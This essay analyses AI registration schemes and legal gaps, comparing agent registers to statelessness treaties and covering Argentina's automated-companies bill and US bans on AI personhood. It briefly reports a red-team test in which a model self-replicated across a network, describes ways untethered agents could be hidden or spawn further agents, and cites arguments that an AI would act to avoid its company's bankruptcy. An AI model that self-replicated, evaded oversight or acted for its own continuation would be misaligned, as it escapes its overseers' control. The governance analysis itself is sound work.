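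The most developed scheme for agents is the three-tier register that Werbach (2026) proposes in *Agents, Inc*. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, so that a court can tell which agent acted. Standard registration creates a "legal-governance object", which gives the deployer certain legal protections. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), this object would record the agent's function, its responsible deployer, the data it may use and how independently it acts. Full registration adds a surety bond, which guarantees money for claims and is held in a program that can pay out automatically. It also requires a Ricardian contract, which both people and software can read, for resolving disputes.

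Registration would be voluntary, and the main incentive Werbach offers deployers is limited liability. Suppose Maria runs a small travel business and her booking agent buys two hundred tickets to the wrong city. Without registration, she might owe the whole loss and have to sell her house. If she had registered the agent, her liability would be capped. A court could remove this protection if she had abused it, as it can with a company's owners. Insurers could use registration records to price cover, and affordable insurance would give other businesses a reason to register. Werbach expects this cycle to sustain itself without a government mandate.

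Limiting Maria's liability would reduce what the people her agent harms can recover from her. Creditors who cannot reach a company's owner can still claim what the company owns, but a registered object owns nothing. The bond has to take the place of those assets, and only the top tier requires one. Unless the standard tier offers only modest protections, deployers of the riskiest agents could use it to limit their liability without posting a bond. They might also divide a business among hundreds of agents, as Zucca fears owners of AI companies would do. Fraudsters who want to stay anonymous have no use for limited liability, because nobody can find them to sue them.

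Blycha and colleagues would leave deployers less choice. Under their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, published in November 2026, every agent that does anything of consequence, and the data it uses, would need a register entry tied to an identified person or company. A founding document would record who created the agent and with what authority. The deployer would also write the limits of that authority into an agreement that software can check. If a builder allowed his agent to spend £10,000 on timber and it tried to spend £12,000, a program would block the order or send it to him for approval. The timber merchant's software would reject any agent without a valid entry.

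The scheme addresses two ways of escaping responsibility. In the first, the builder says that he never directed or foresaw what his agent did. A written limit would make that harder to argue in a dispute with the merchant, although Blycha and colleagues concede that they have not worked out its effect on claims by outsiders. A passer-by injured by a delivery robot, for example, never agreed to the builder's document. In the second, the deployer has died, dissolved its company or hidden its identity from the start. An agent with no responsible person could not obtain an entry, so it could not buy computing power or sell its work to anyone who followed the rule.

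Agents that copy themselves are the hardest test for registration. Blycha and colleagues describe an experiment by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines in a network in four of five trials, after the testers had made breaking in trivially easy. Registration would not stop such a model from taking over a computer and running on it. It would only make trading difficult for the model. This protection would be weak in the early years, when many businesses still dealt with unregistered agents, so Blycha and colleagues want registration to be a condition of deployment from the outset.

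Blycha and colleagues' main example, Australia's Robodebt scandal, supports registration less well than they suggest. In that scandal, an automated method of averaging people's incomes produced unlawful debts for welfare recipients. They argue that an agent without a registered identity leaves citizens in a similar position, with no record against which to pursue a remedy. But Australians already knew that their government was responsible for Robodebt, so they would have learned nothing new from a name on a register. A checkable record of the legal rules behind each decision might have helped them.

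A government could run this register itself or accredit an independent operator. Either way, the register would rely on technical protocols owned by a private company, Nooriam, which for now also handles their testing and certification. Blycha and colleagues suggest that a standards body could take over later. States would probably insist on that before making registration a condition of doing business. Blycha and colleagues also predict that registration would raise national income, but acknowledge that the economic effect still needs measuring.

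Making other businesses responsible for checking agents has critics. Broughel notes that such a rule would in practice place liability on compute providers, payment companies and other firms that deal with agents. A cautious payment company might then refuse agents from small or unfamiliar deployers, including properly registered ones, because it would gain little from accepting them and could face heavy liability for a mistake.

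Private registers would avoid some of this pressure. AI Frontiers describes one in which counterparties decide how much to check, so a shop could ignore an agent's identity for a small sale and a bank could ask for proof of authority before a large transfer. Hadfield objects that a private scheme binds only its members and the parties to a transaction, so it would not help the injured passer-by. *Registration of Owner-Less Agents as Economic Principals* (Morrison, 2026), a technical draft, moves furthest from the idea of a named owner. It describes how an agent with no person or organisation behind it could pay to register itself. The entry would prove that the agent existed, but a creditor who looked it up would find nobody else to pursue.

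### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Who registers | What triggers the duty | What the entry contains | Who can read it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk database (rules apply from December 2027) | Provider, and public bodies for their own use | A use listed in Annex III, even if the provider thinks the system is not high-risk | Provider, trade name, purpose, countries of sale | Everyone, except for police and migration entries | Large providers risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
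| EU notification of large models (in force) | Developer | More than 10^25 training operations, or a Commission decision | Evidence that the model meets the test | The Commission; the public sees a list of models | The Commission can designate the model anyway |
| China's filings (in force) | Service provider | A service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people | Company, type of algorithm, use, self-assessment | The regulator; the public sees basic details | Fines or suspension |
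| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer | A model above 10^26 training operations and revenue above $500 million | Identity of the business | The state; incident reports are exempt from public records law | $1,000 a day |
| National model registry (proposals of 2023 and 2024) | Developer | A model beyond the frontier at the time | Size, training data, computing power, capabilities, test results | Government only | Customers may not use the model; fines for the developer |
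| Tiered agent register (proposal of 2026) | Deployer, by choice | The deployer wants legal protection | Identifier; higher tiers add function, deployer, permissions and a bond | Courts, insurers and trading partners | No protection from liability |
| Autonomy Under Law Architecture (proposal of 2026) | Deployer | An agent acts in any matter of consequence | Responsible person and a link to the agent's authority | Trading partners can verify the entry; contracts stay private | Others refuse to deal with the agent |

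Because the triggers differ, a model can be covered by one register but not another. Suppose a Canadian company with revenues of $2 billion trains a general-purpose model, Heron, using 3 × 10^25 operations and sells it in Europe and the United States. That is three times the European threshold, so the company has to notify the Commission. It is less than a third of New York's threshold, so the company does not have to register there because of Heron.

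Heron would not go in the EU's high-risk database either, until somebody used it for a purpose on the list. If a Dutch firm built it into a tool for screening job applicants, the firm would have to register the tool. Under the scheme proposed by Blycha and colleagues, every agent running on Heron that did anything of consequence would need its own entry, so one model could account for thousands.

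Suppose the company trains a successor with 2 × 10^26 operations. It would then have to register in New York as well. A start-up with revenues of $80 million that used borrowed money to train an equally large model would not, although its model might be just as dangerous. These differences may be justified. New York wanted to spare small companies, and the EU database deals with unfair decisions about jobs and benefits, which a small program can make as easily as a large one. But an official who found no entry for a model could not tell whether its developer had broken the law or had never had to register.

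### No register assigns a system to a state

Each scheme covers the market or territory of one jurisdiction. The EU's rules apply to a Canadian provider because it sells in Europe, and New York's apply to a developer because of what it does in New York. Heron could appear on several registers, just as a medicine can be approved in twenty countries, and this would usually cause no trouble. It could also appear on none if its developer kept it off the relevant markets or stayed below every threshold.

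Some of the proposals do address coordination between countries. McKernon and colleagues want national registries to follow international standards and share information in an emergency, but each country would still decide which models to register. Blycha and colleagues come closer to assigning systems to states when they discuss military alliances, in which each country would enter its own forces' systems on its national register. It is obvious which country should register an army's drone, but a commercial model such as Heron has links to several countries, and none of the schemes has a rule for choosing among them.

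The registers connect a system to a person or company, which is enough as long as that person or company exists and a court can reach it. If Heron's developer went bankrupt while copies of the model were still running in several countries, the old entries would show who used to be responsible but would not oblige Canada, or any other state, to take over.

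## How an AI system could belong to no state, or to several

A missing registration is a gap only if the system ought to be on some state's register. For people, the claim that everyone should belong to a state rests on article 15 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone the right to a nationality, and on two treaties that try to make this right effective. No treaty requires every AI system, or even every powerful one, to have a registering state, so calling a missing entry a gap is a judgement about what states should do. The treaties on statelessness are still the best guide to how such gaps arise, because their drafters had to deal with people who belonged to no country even though no country had broken its own law.

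### How people become stateless

The 1954 *Convention relating to the Status of Stateless Persons*, published by UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, defines a stateless person in Article 1 as one "not considered as a national by any State under the operation of its law". The definition depends on a person's status in law, not on their papers. A farmer whose birth nobody recorded may well be a citizen of the country where he has always lived, although he cannot prove it. A stateless woman may carry an official identity card, because the treaty obliges states to issue identity papers to stateless people on their territory who have no valid travel document.

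Many people are recognised neither as citizens by any state nor as stateless. Manby points out in *Schrödinger's Citizenship* that international lawyers have no agreed term for such people. UNHCR uses the phrase "undetermined nationality". It promotes birth registration partly because a record of a child's birthplace and parents helps the child prove a link to a state later.

Two reasonable nationality laws can together leave a person stateless. Suppose a couple from a country that grants nationality only by birthplace have a daughter in a country that grants it only by parentage. Neither country considers her a national. If the two countries swapped rules, she would have both nationalities. Goodwin-Gill's *Convention relating to the Status of Stateless Persons* lists both multiple nationality and statelessness as nationality problems.

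People also lose nationalities they once had. A country may cancel a woman's citizenship when she marries a foreigner, before her husband's country has made her a citizen. Governments also strip people of citizenship as a punishment, and some people lose theirs when borders change.

The later treaty, the 1961 *Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness* (full text published by UNHCR), aims to prevent statelessness. States may keep either the birthplace rule or the parentage rule, but under article 1 they must grant nationality to a person born on their territory "who would otherwise be stateless", either automatically at birth or on application. A state that requires an application may set only a few conditions, such as up to five years' residence immediately beforehand and no conviction for an offence against national security, and it must accept anyone who meets them. It can also make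 a child wait until she is eighteen to apply. The couple's daughter would therefore be entitled to a nationality, but she might spend her whole childhood without one.

Other articles cover people whom this duty does not reach. If a child is born in a country that has not joined the treaty, the duty passes to a parent's country if that country has joined. A state must presume that an abandoned baby found on its territory was born there to its own citizens, unless there is proof otherwise. A birth on a ship or aircraft counts as a birth in the state where the ship is flagged or the aircraft is registered. States must not normally take away a person's nationality if that would leave them with none. Fraud is one of the exceptions, but moving abroad or failing to register is rarely a good enough reason. In 1974, the UN General Assembly chose UNHCR to examine individual claims under the treaty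 and help people present them to governments.

### An agent with links to three states

A legislature could write rules for AI systems that resemble the birthplace and parentage rules for citizenship. The first would depend on where the servers are, and the second on where the developer is incorporated.

Suppose a company incorporated in state A develops Tern, an agent that orders stock for shops, and runs it on servers in state B. State A registers only systems that run on its territory, and state B registers only systems that its own companies develop. Tern is therefore on no register, even though its developer has obeyed both countries' laws. If A and B exchanged rules, both would register it.

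| Rule in state A | Rule in state B | Who registers Tern |
|---|---|---|
| Systems running on its territory | Systems its companies develop | Nobody |
| Systems its companies develop | Systems running on its territory | Both |
| Systems running on its territory | Systems running on its territory | B |
| Systems its companies develop | Systems its companies develop | A |

If A and B have the same rule, exactly one of them registers Tern, whichever rule they share. This is the simplest argument for harmonising registration, but it works only if Tern has one developer and runs in one country. A shared server rule would produce two entries if Tern ran on servers in both A and B, and a shared developer rule would do the same if companies in A and B had developed it together.

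Suppose that the shop using Tern is in state C, which forbids the registration of AI systems. If neither A nor B registers Tern, C cannot do so either, even though its shopkeepers lose money when Tern orders the wrong goods. If both A and B register it, B might make its suppliers liable for dealing with unregistered agents, a measure that Pearson considers, while courts in C might refuse to give the registration any effect. The shop would then need the registration to buy flour abroad but could not rely on it in a lawsuit at home.

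Nobody has yet passed a ban as broad as C's. According to Alexander and Caviola, legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal status, and a Wisconsin bill would have barred them from holding any legal rights or responsibilities. Such a law would prevent a state from registering Tern as a person, but not necessarily from listing it as a product.

Double registration would matter most if the two registrations imposed conflicting duties. If Tern overcharged several hundred shops, state A might order the developer to delete it, while state B, whose police were still investigating, ordered the server owner to preserve it. If A recognised Tern as a person and B did not, they might also disagree about whether anyone could lawfully delete it.

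### A default rule for AI systems

States could close the gap with a rule modelled on article 1 of the 1961 Convention, requiring a state to register any AI system that runs on its territory and would otherwise be on no state's register. State B would then have to register Tern. Neither A nor B would have to change its ordinary rule, so this one would be easier to negotiate than a single worldwide test. It would not prevent double registration, just as the 1961 Convention is meant to ensure that people have at least one nationality but does not stop them from having several.

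State B could apply the rule only if it knew what other states had done. An official considering a child's claim usually has to check the law of the parents' country or countries. Tern might be connected to its developer, the developer's parent company and shops in thirty countries. Officials would need access to one another's registers, or to a shared index of them, and someone would have to settle doubtful cases, as UNHCR helps to do for people.

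The default rule is harder to apply if Tern runs in two countries at once. Suppose half its servers are in B and half in D, and both states have accepted the rule. State B could argue that Tern would not otherwise be unregistered, because D must register it, and D could say the same about B. This problem does not arise for children, because each is born in one place. A default rule for software would need a tie-break, such as the country with the most servers or the country where the system first ran.

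Even a good tie-break would not keep the gap closed, because an AI system's servers, unlike a child's birthplace, can change. Tern's developer could move it from B to D over a weekend. If D had not accepted the default rule, B's duty would end when Tern left, A would still register only what ran on its own territory, and Tern would again be on no register. A developer that disliked B's inspectors would have a reason to move its system to avoid registration.

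Two rules in the 1961 Convention could be adapted to close this gap. The first falls back on a parent's nationality. Under an equivalent rule, A, as the developer's state, would have to register Tern whenever the hosting state would not. This should work when the developer is an ordinary company, but it fails if A has also not joined or if nobody knows who the developer is. The second rule prevents a person from losing one nationality before gaining another. Under its equivalent, State B's entry would stay in force until another state opened one. That would keep Tern on a register but leave B with duties concerning a system that its inspectors could no longer visit or switch off. The fallback to the developer's state seems better, since A would at least have a company within its jurisdiction.

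### Kinds of registration gap

In Tern's case, no state's law covers the system. In other cases, a state's law covers the system, but the state is unwilling to register it. Registration would give the state duties, and it may see little benefit in answering for an agent whose users and profits are elsewhere, especially one that has already caused damage. The drafters of the 1961 Convention expected states to be similarly reluctant to accept people, so they limited the grounds on which a state can refuse an applicant. States would probably insist on more freedom to refuse software.

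Thresholds also create gaps, and systems made of several agents could widen them. Srinivasan (2026) argues that current proposals on liability assume one developer, one deployer and one user, while companies are already building tools that let agents from different providers work together. Registers can rest on the same assumption. Suppose a firm combines five models from five developers, each trained with 8 × 10^24 operations. None reaches the European Union's threshold of 10^25, although their combined training is four times that amount. Training does not add up this simply in practice, and the five models may be no more dangerous together than apart. But if a regulator looked only at individual models, the combined system would have no register entry to help it assess the danger.

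Concealment is more like the farmer's missing papers than like statelessness. Some state's law requires an entry, but the developer has made none or a false one. Pearson describes several ways of hiding an agent, including stolen credentials, privately owned hardware and a paid front man who opens accounts in his own name. Checks by companies that rent out computing power would work best while a few large firms owned most of it, but would miss anyone running an open model on a private machine. Harmonising the rules would not remove this kind of gap, although it would help if states shared what they found.

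Finally, an entry can lapse. The developer may go bankrupt, sell the system to a foreign buyer or retrain it so heavily that the old description no longer fits. If A strikes out its entry on the day of a sale and the buyer's country takes six months to make a new one, the system is unregistered for that time even though everyone has followed the rules. The 1961 Convention deals with a similar danger for people by making the loss of one nationality, for example after an adoption, depend on having another. A rule for transfers of AI systems could do the same fairly easily. Modifications are harder to cover, because officials would first have to agree on when a retrained or copied system counts as a new one.

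### Agents with no identifiable owner

All these cases assume that a determined investigator could find a developer or deployer, but recent work also considers agents whose developer and deployer nobody could identify. Shruti Rajagopalan, of George Mason University's Mercatus Center, divides deployments into three categories in a 2026 paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. In the simplest, one firm builds and deploys the agent. In the second, the developer and deployer are different but known. In the third, neither is identifiable.

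Rajagopalan tests each category against agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability. All five fail at some point for agents with no identifiable developer or deployer, because each requires someone to bear responsibility. Under strict liability, for example, a victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, but still needs someone to sue.

Pearson calls such agents "untethered" and explains how they might arise. Some people already set agents free on purpose, and some platforms sell agents with no activity logs or off-switch. A creator may die while the agent keeps running, or may live in a country that foreign courts cannot reach, such as North Korea. An agent may also start other agents, which start more, until nobody can connect the last one's actions to the person who launched the first. These routes are plausible, but Pearson's essay is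 exploratory and does not estimate how many untethered agents exist.

The developer fallback is useless here. A foundling rule might do better. A state that discovered an ownerless agent on a server in its territory would have to presume that the agent was its own, register it, and decide whether to contain it, shut it down or find it a guardian. This would at least make one government responsible for the agent, but it would also discourage governments from looking. People usually find abandoned babies by chance, and few would leave one behind to save the state trouble. Finding a hidden agent takes skilled investigators, and a country that paid for good ones would have to deal with more agents than a neighbour that paid for none. States might accept the rule more readily if it required them only to contain the agent and tell others about it.

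Making the agent a legal person would not be enough either. Rajagopalan argues that nonhuman persons, from Roman associations to companies and Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could question, prosecute and replace. An ownerless agent has no such officeholders. If a court made it a defendant, it would have no representative and no assets, and the court would have no means of stopping its conduct.

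Rajagopalan's alternative has six layers, adapted from the rules for ships, aircraft, drones and road vehicles. Someone registers the agent, the agent identifies itself when it acts, and others can verify the identification. The responsible party shows that it can pay for damage, records trace the agent over its lifetime, and an authority can suspend it. An agent that cannot show a registration would be like a stateless ship, and any business that complied with the rules could refuse to serve it. The scheme would make untethered agents rarer and make it harder for them to operate, but it could not provide an owner for an agent that has none. Pearson expects it to catch mainly agents that were already fairly law-abiding.

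Pearson also notices a paradox in requiring an agent to deposit money before it can register. An agent with no owner would have to earn the money first, so it would operate unregistered until it could afford the deposit.

### What statelessness could mean for software

Being stateless is itself a hardship for a person. The 1954 Convention reduces that hardship by giving stateless people access to courts, elementary schooling on the same terms as citizens, and protection against expulsion if they are in the country lawfully. When they need a document that a foreigner's own government would normally provide, the country where they live must arrange a substitute. But UNHCR stresses that this protection does not replace a nationality.

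A ship without a state loses the protection of a flag, which matters because it sails on seas that belong to no country. Tern, by contrast, always runs on a machine in some country, and its developer, host and users are in countries too. If Tern is an object, its lack of registration harms only the people who need to find someone responsible for it, and "unregistered" would describe it better than "stateless".

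The word "stateless" also leads to opposite policies depending on the comparison. Under the treaties, a person's statelessness is a reason for a state to help her, whereas in Rajagopalan's scheme an agent's statelessness is a reason for businesses to turn it away. A legislature that borrowed the term without choosing between these meanings could end up promising to protect the same agents it had told companies to refuse.

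The comparison with people becomes much closer if a state recognises an AI system as a non-fictional person. Alexander and colleagues note that people who lack a legal identity may become stateless. An AI system could have a legal identity and still be stateless. If A issued Tern an existence certificate but no country granted it citizenship, Tern would fit the wording of the 1954 definition, provided that "person" included machines. Alexander and Simon argue that people need a state's recognition to use their rights, because states guarantee and enforce those rights. A would recognise Tern, but no state would owe it the protection due to a citizen.

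Other countries would almost certainly deny that the treaty applied to Tern. If they accepted that it did, article 12 would require Tern's status to be governed by the law of the country where it was domiciled or, if it had no domicile, where it resided. For stateless human beings, that law governs matters such as marriage, but their status as persons never depends on it. Tern's might, so a move to servers in C could change it from a person into property. The drafters of 1954 had no reason to consider this, and their treaty offers little guidance on it.

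### Do existing laws already supply a responsible state?

A serious objection to worrying about registration gaps at all is that states already have power over what happens on their territory. State B can order the company that owns the servers to switch Tern off, State A can fine the developer, and State C can prosecute the shop. None of them needs a register entry to do so. On this view, three states are responsible for Tern, and its absence from their registers is a matter of record-keeping.

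International law may also require these states to act. According to Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, it "arguably" obliges states to exercise due diligence when they allow people to develop or deploy AI agents on their territory. B would then have to try to prevent harm that an agent on its servers might do abroad, including to private companies and individuals. Alexander and Simon add that human rights treaties oblige states to protect people's lives, and that a state can sometimes break international law by failing to stop killings by private groups. They leave open whether an AI system could count as such a group.

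Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argued in March 2026 that AI does not create a legal vacuum. He wrote that states are responsible for the reasonably foreseeable effects of the systems they deploy, even if nobody can reconstruct why a system behaved as it did. His example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that was reportedly built to attack particular industrial control systems but spread far beyond them. His argument is good for governments' own cyber weapons, but it does not extend easily to Tern, which a private company built and a shop was using. Just Security points out that an AI agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, and that states are usually responsible only for harm they could have foreseen.

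The objection does show that a registration gap is different from a gap in jurisdiction. If Tern damages a business in B, the victim can complain to B's courts whether or not any country has registered the system. This is probably enough for most commercial agents, whose developers want customers and have offices. But territorial jurisdiction does not settle which state has to act when several can. State B may assume that A is supervising the developer, while A assumes that B is watching the servers. Registration could make one of them answerable for failing to act, though it would not add to either state's jurisdiction.

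When several states act, their claims overlap. A developer's home state can affect users on every continent. According to Verfassungsblog's *Banned From the Future* (2026), the US Department of Commerce issued a directive in June 2026 barring foreigners from Mythos and Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models. A Belgian hospital that depended on one of those models would have been subject to the directive, however carefully Belgium supervised the hospital. Registration would have helped only if states had also agreed that the registering state had the final say on certain matters, or had to consult the others first.

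Enforcement is weak as well. International law has no central enforcement body, and Just Security notes that political divisions often paralyse the UN Security Council, so much depends on each country's courts and regulators. Oweke argues in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* that differences between countries' AI laws make it harder to apply shared rules on responsibility when harm crosses borders. He gives the example of cancer-detection systems that misdiagnose patients in poorer countries because the training data came mainly from rich ones. The patients' government has full power over its own hospitals but may have little influence over the foreign company that trained the system. An entry on the company's national register might help that government find out who built the system and how, but would not give it any power over the builder.

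The strongest reply to the territorial argument is that software can move between countries and run in several at once. Pearson imagines an agent that makes legal decisions on servers in Singapore, makes financial decisions in Delaware and processes data in Ireland, choosing each place for its favourable laws. By the time a court in one country has ordered a host to stop the agent, the agent may be running in another. Each new host state would then have a duty of due diligence, but a state can do very little about an agent it does not know is on its territory.

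This reply is weaker when the developer is known. If Tern's owner keeps moving it to avoid inspectors, A can still fine the company or order it to bring the agent back. Moving an agent puts it completely beyond territorial power only when the people behind it are also unknown or out of reach, and registration would help least with those agents. More often, the company is known and has servers in several countries. A shared rule could then keep officials from arguing over who should act while the agent is still running.

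## National laws that already conflict

Argentina's government has asked Congress to let AI agents run companies with no employees, while four American states have banned legal personhood for AI. A company formed under the Argentine bill could easily have customers in one of those states. This is the closest thing so far to the conflict that Alexander, Simon and Pinard want the UN to manage. The conflict is limited, however, because the bill would give rights to the company, while the software running it would remain a legal object, as it is in Utah.

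Saudi Arabia's announcement about the robot Sophia went further, at least in its wording. If Sophia had received ordinary nationality, other countries would have had to decide whether to accept a robot's passport, but no dispute over this seems to have arisen.

### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 to replace a general companies law in force since 1972. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, told senators that the bill would create two new kinds of company, according to Convergencia Latina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote*. One is the automated company, a corporation managed by software or robots. The other is based on the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose rules are written into programs on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger). News reports often call both "non-human corporations".

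Under Argentina's draft bill, an automated company would do business through algorithms or AI agents and would need no staff. Its name would have to include the word "Automated", according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, so suppliers would know what kind of company they were dealing with. If its founders stated no purpose, it could carry on any lawful business. It could own assets and sign contracts in its own name, as The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) explains.

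An AI agent could not found such a company alone. Article 1 of the government's draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), requires one or more persons to undertake to contribute to the company, and an AI agent is not a person in Argentine law. The Next Web reports that human shareholders would be optional, which is compatible with article 1 because the founding person could be another company. Article 1 also lets a company's statutes send its profits anywhere, so a founder could require an automated company to spend everything it earned on computing power for its own agents.

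The bill requires more human roles for the DAO, although the DAO is supposed to be the more autonomous form. The Next Web lists three: a legal representative for acts that need a person's signature, a compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply, and a promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. The promoter's liability to outsiders ends once the company is properly registered, so it would not help a customer whom the company cheated a year later.

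The original text did not require automated companies to have a responsible human. On 19 August, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, announced that every automated company would need a natural or legal person to answer for it. She promised control that was "concrete, physical, human", according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). But she also said that the management body should include at least one *legal* person competent to control automated systems, and a legal person can be a company. Unless the final wording rules it out, one automated company could supervise another, and an injured customer would have to trace the chain of companies to find a human, if there was one.

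The governing party revived the stalled committee debate on the bill on 11 August and did not expect a vote of the full Senate before the second week of September, as Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado*. The bill had not become law by 27 September, when experts told the news agency EFE that it would make Argentina a "laboratory of artificial impunity" (*Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*, 2026). A separate bill in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies. It provides for registration within 24 hours, but adds rules on human responsibility, identifying a company's real owners and safeguards for third parties.

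Argentina's provinces may resist too. In *Resolución Nº 14*, the Senate of Corrientes province asked that provincial powers be respected and named several articles of the government's bill, including the one on entering companies in the public register. Agreeing on who controls a register can be difficult even within one country.

### The dispute between Milei and Harari

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that company law depends on an accountable human behind a company's decisions. Without one, a company's victims face the kind of liability gap that the law is meant to prevent. Harari added that a court cannot send an AI to prison, that AI may be especially good at finding loopholes, and that an AI would do everything it could to avoid bankruptcy, which for it would be like death. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company. Harari answered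 that the company burned the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia", a reference to the colonial city that the Dutch built on the site.

Milei replied on 18 June in an official statement, Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He argued that legal personhood gives a business its own assets and gives claimants a single place to bring claims against it. If companies run by AI are riskier than others, their victims have a greater need for both. He wrote that humans look for loopholes too, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after the Enron fraud. Automated companies would face the same penalties as any other. He also thought Harari had contradicted himself, since an AI that feared bankruptcy as death would have more reason than a human executive to obey the law.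 He added that the East India Company could wage war and sign treaties only because the Dutch state had given it those powers, and that an Argentine court could dissolve an automated company or seize its assets.

Milei is right about the East India Company. On assets, he says he would rather have a net worth to claim against than "no protection at all", which is a fair comparison for a victim of an ownerless agent. But most agents have owners. If Lucía's trading agent carelessly loses $200,000 of a client's money, the client can pursue her savings and her flat. If an automated company ran the agent instead, the client might recover only what the company had in the bank.

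On deterrence, both men assume that an AI agent would care whether its company survived. Nobody has shown this, and an agent that did care might still break the law to save the company if it expected to get away with it, as human executives have done. Bankruptcy also would not be much like death, because Lucía could register a new company the next morning and run the same model in it. Harari's argument seems stronger here. But a rule that put a human's own money at risk would answer much of his objection, and the August amendment could become such a rule if its drafters wrote it carefully.

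Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, sided with Harari and wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. Milei could agree, because under his bill the company would have legal standing, not the agent.

### American laws against AI personhood

Idaho passed the first American ban on legal personhood for AI in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The law also denies personhood to environmental entities, inanimate objects and animals, and its main targets were environmentalists and animal rights campaigners. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Alexander and Caviola counted Tennessee as the fourth state by September 2026.

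Later bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin are more specific. They declare that AI systems are not sentient and list what they may not do, such as marry, own property, hold corporate office or bear responsibility for harm. Some sponsors have religious reasons. Thaddeus Claggett, who introduced Ohio's bill, holds that only humans are made in the image of God, and told reporters that a donkey would not be human even if it could speak.

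Alexander and Caviola call these laws premature. They expect little immediate effect, because AI systems have no rights to lose. The laws mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood in their rulings, as American judges arguably could. On practical grounds, they argue that legal status might make advanced agents easier to control, because an agent with goals of its own would need money or computing power to pursue them, and a judge could punish it by taking those resources away, whether or not it was conscious. They also argue that legislatures cannot settle a scientific dispute about consciousness by voting on it, and that laws are hard to repeal.

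They accept that AI personhood has dangers, such as an agent using property rights to accumulate power, but would address each danger with a narrow ban. For example, a state worried about marriages between humans and AI systems could forbid them and refuse to recognise any performed abroad.

The point about consciousness is sound, and the clauses declaring AI non-sentient add nothing useful to a ban. The argument that these laws are hard to undo is weaker, because a legislature can repeal a ban by an ordinary vote. Recognition would be much harder to reverse, because by Alexander's own account, a state that recognised an AI system as a non-fictional person and later changed its mind would commit a grave wrong. A legislature that has to decide too early would therefore do less lasting damage by banning personhood than by granting it. This does not justify a ban that also rules out a limited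 status designed only to make AI agents pay for harm.

### An Argentine company in a Utah court

Private international law, the rules courts use when a case has links to more than one country, already covers foreign companies. Courts normally recognise a company validly formed in another country and apply that country's law to decide who may manage it. Some European countries instead apply the law of the place where the company has its real head office. That test would be hard to apply to a company managed by programs on rented servers.

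A court can refuse to apply foreign law that offends the public policy of its own state. American judges do this sparingly. Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge on New York's highest court, explained in 1918 that the foreign rule must conflict with some fundamental principle of justice or morals, not merely differ from the local rule.

Suppose Congress passes the bill and a founder registers Calandria Automatizada in Buenos Aires. Its AI agents sell irrigation pumps, and a dealer in Utah takes delivery of $80,000 worth but doesn't pay. Calandria sues him, and his lawyer argues that Utah law forbids the court to treat an AI as a legal person. Calandria's lawyer replies that the plaintiff is a company and that the AI merely manages it.

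Calandria would probably win this point. Alexander and Caviola note that the American bans do not address whether non-persons can run a corporation. Utah also passed its own DAO law in 2023, so a judge could hardly find that a company run largely by software offends the state's deepest principles. A federal court would look to Argentine law to decide whether Calandria could sue.

If Calandria did regular business in Utah, it would normally have to register there as a foreign company before it could sue. It would also need a lawyer, who would want to know who was entitled to instruct her. The responsible person that Bullrich promised would help with this.

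If the pumps turn out to be faulty and the dealer sues Calandria, his interests reverse. He now wants the court to recognise the company, because it owns the money he hopes to recover. If Utah refused, he might be able to sue Calandria's founder personally, which would suit him if the founder were rich and easy to find. If the founder were another automated company, he might have nobody to sue. A Utah judgment that denied Calandria's existence would also be useless in Argentina, where he would have to go to seize the company's bank account. A strict policy of refusing recognition could therefore hurt the local people it was meant to protect.

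A law like Ohio's bill, which would bar AI from holding corporate office, would make the case harder. But a judge might well apply it only to Ohio's own companies, since Argentine law would decide who could manage Calandria. The legislature would have to say explicitly that the ban covered foreign companies.

These disputes would be expensive but fairly ordinary, and courts could settle most of them with existing rules. The conflict would be much more serious if Argentina recognised Calandria's agents themselves as persons. Utah's law would then forbid its courts to accept the personhood Argentina had granted, and no ruling about companies could resolve the conflict. That future dispute would be a stronger reason for coordination than anything in the present bill.

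### Competition for registrations

Wyoming and the Marshall Islands sought business from organisations run by software before Argentina did. In 2021, Wyoming passed a law that let decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), including those managed by algorithms, register as limited liability companies. The Marshall Islands, which also earns money by registering foreign-owned ships, passed its own DAO law in 2022. A programmer in Lisbon could use either law without moving.

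Sturzenegger openly wants the same kind of advantage. When he announced the plan, he predicted that AI agents would account for 90 per cent of economic output within ten years. According to El Cronista, Argentina could attract many of these ventures by registering them first and earn income from their presence. Sturzenegger later told senators that there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe, as Ybarra reported in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (2026).

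A country that competes in this way could collect fees and taxes while people elsewhere bore much of the harm. That would give it a reason to ask applicants few questions, and put pressure on rival countries to ask even fewer. One clause of the Argentine bill could limit such checks. Marval reports that it would prevent public registries from issuing resolutions that restrict what the law allows or add conditions to it. Suppose one founder registered 500 automated companies, all running the same model. An official in Buenos Aires might want to require proof of insurance from such founders, but her office could not do so unless the law provided for it.

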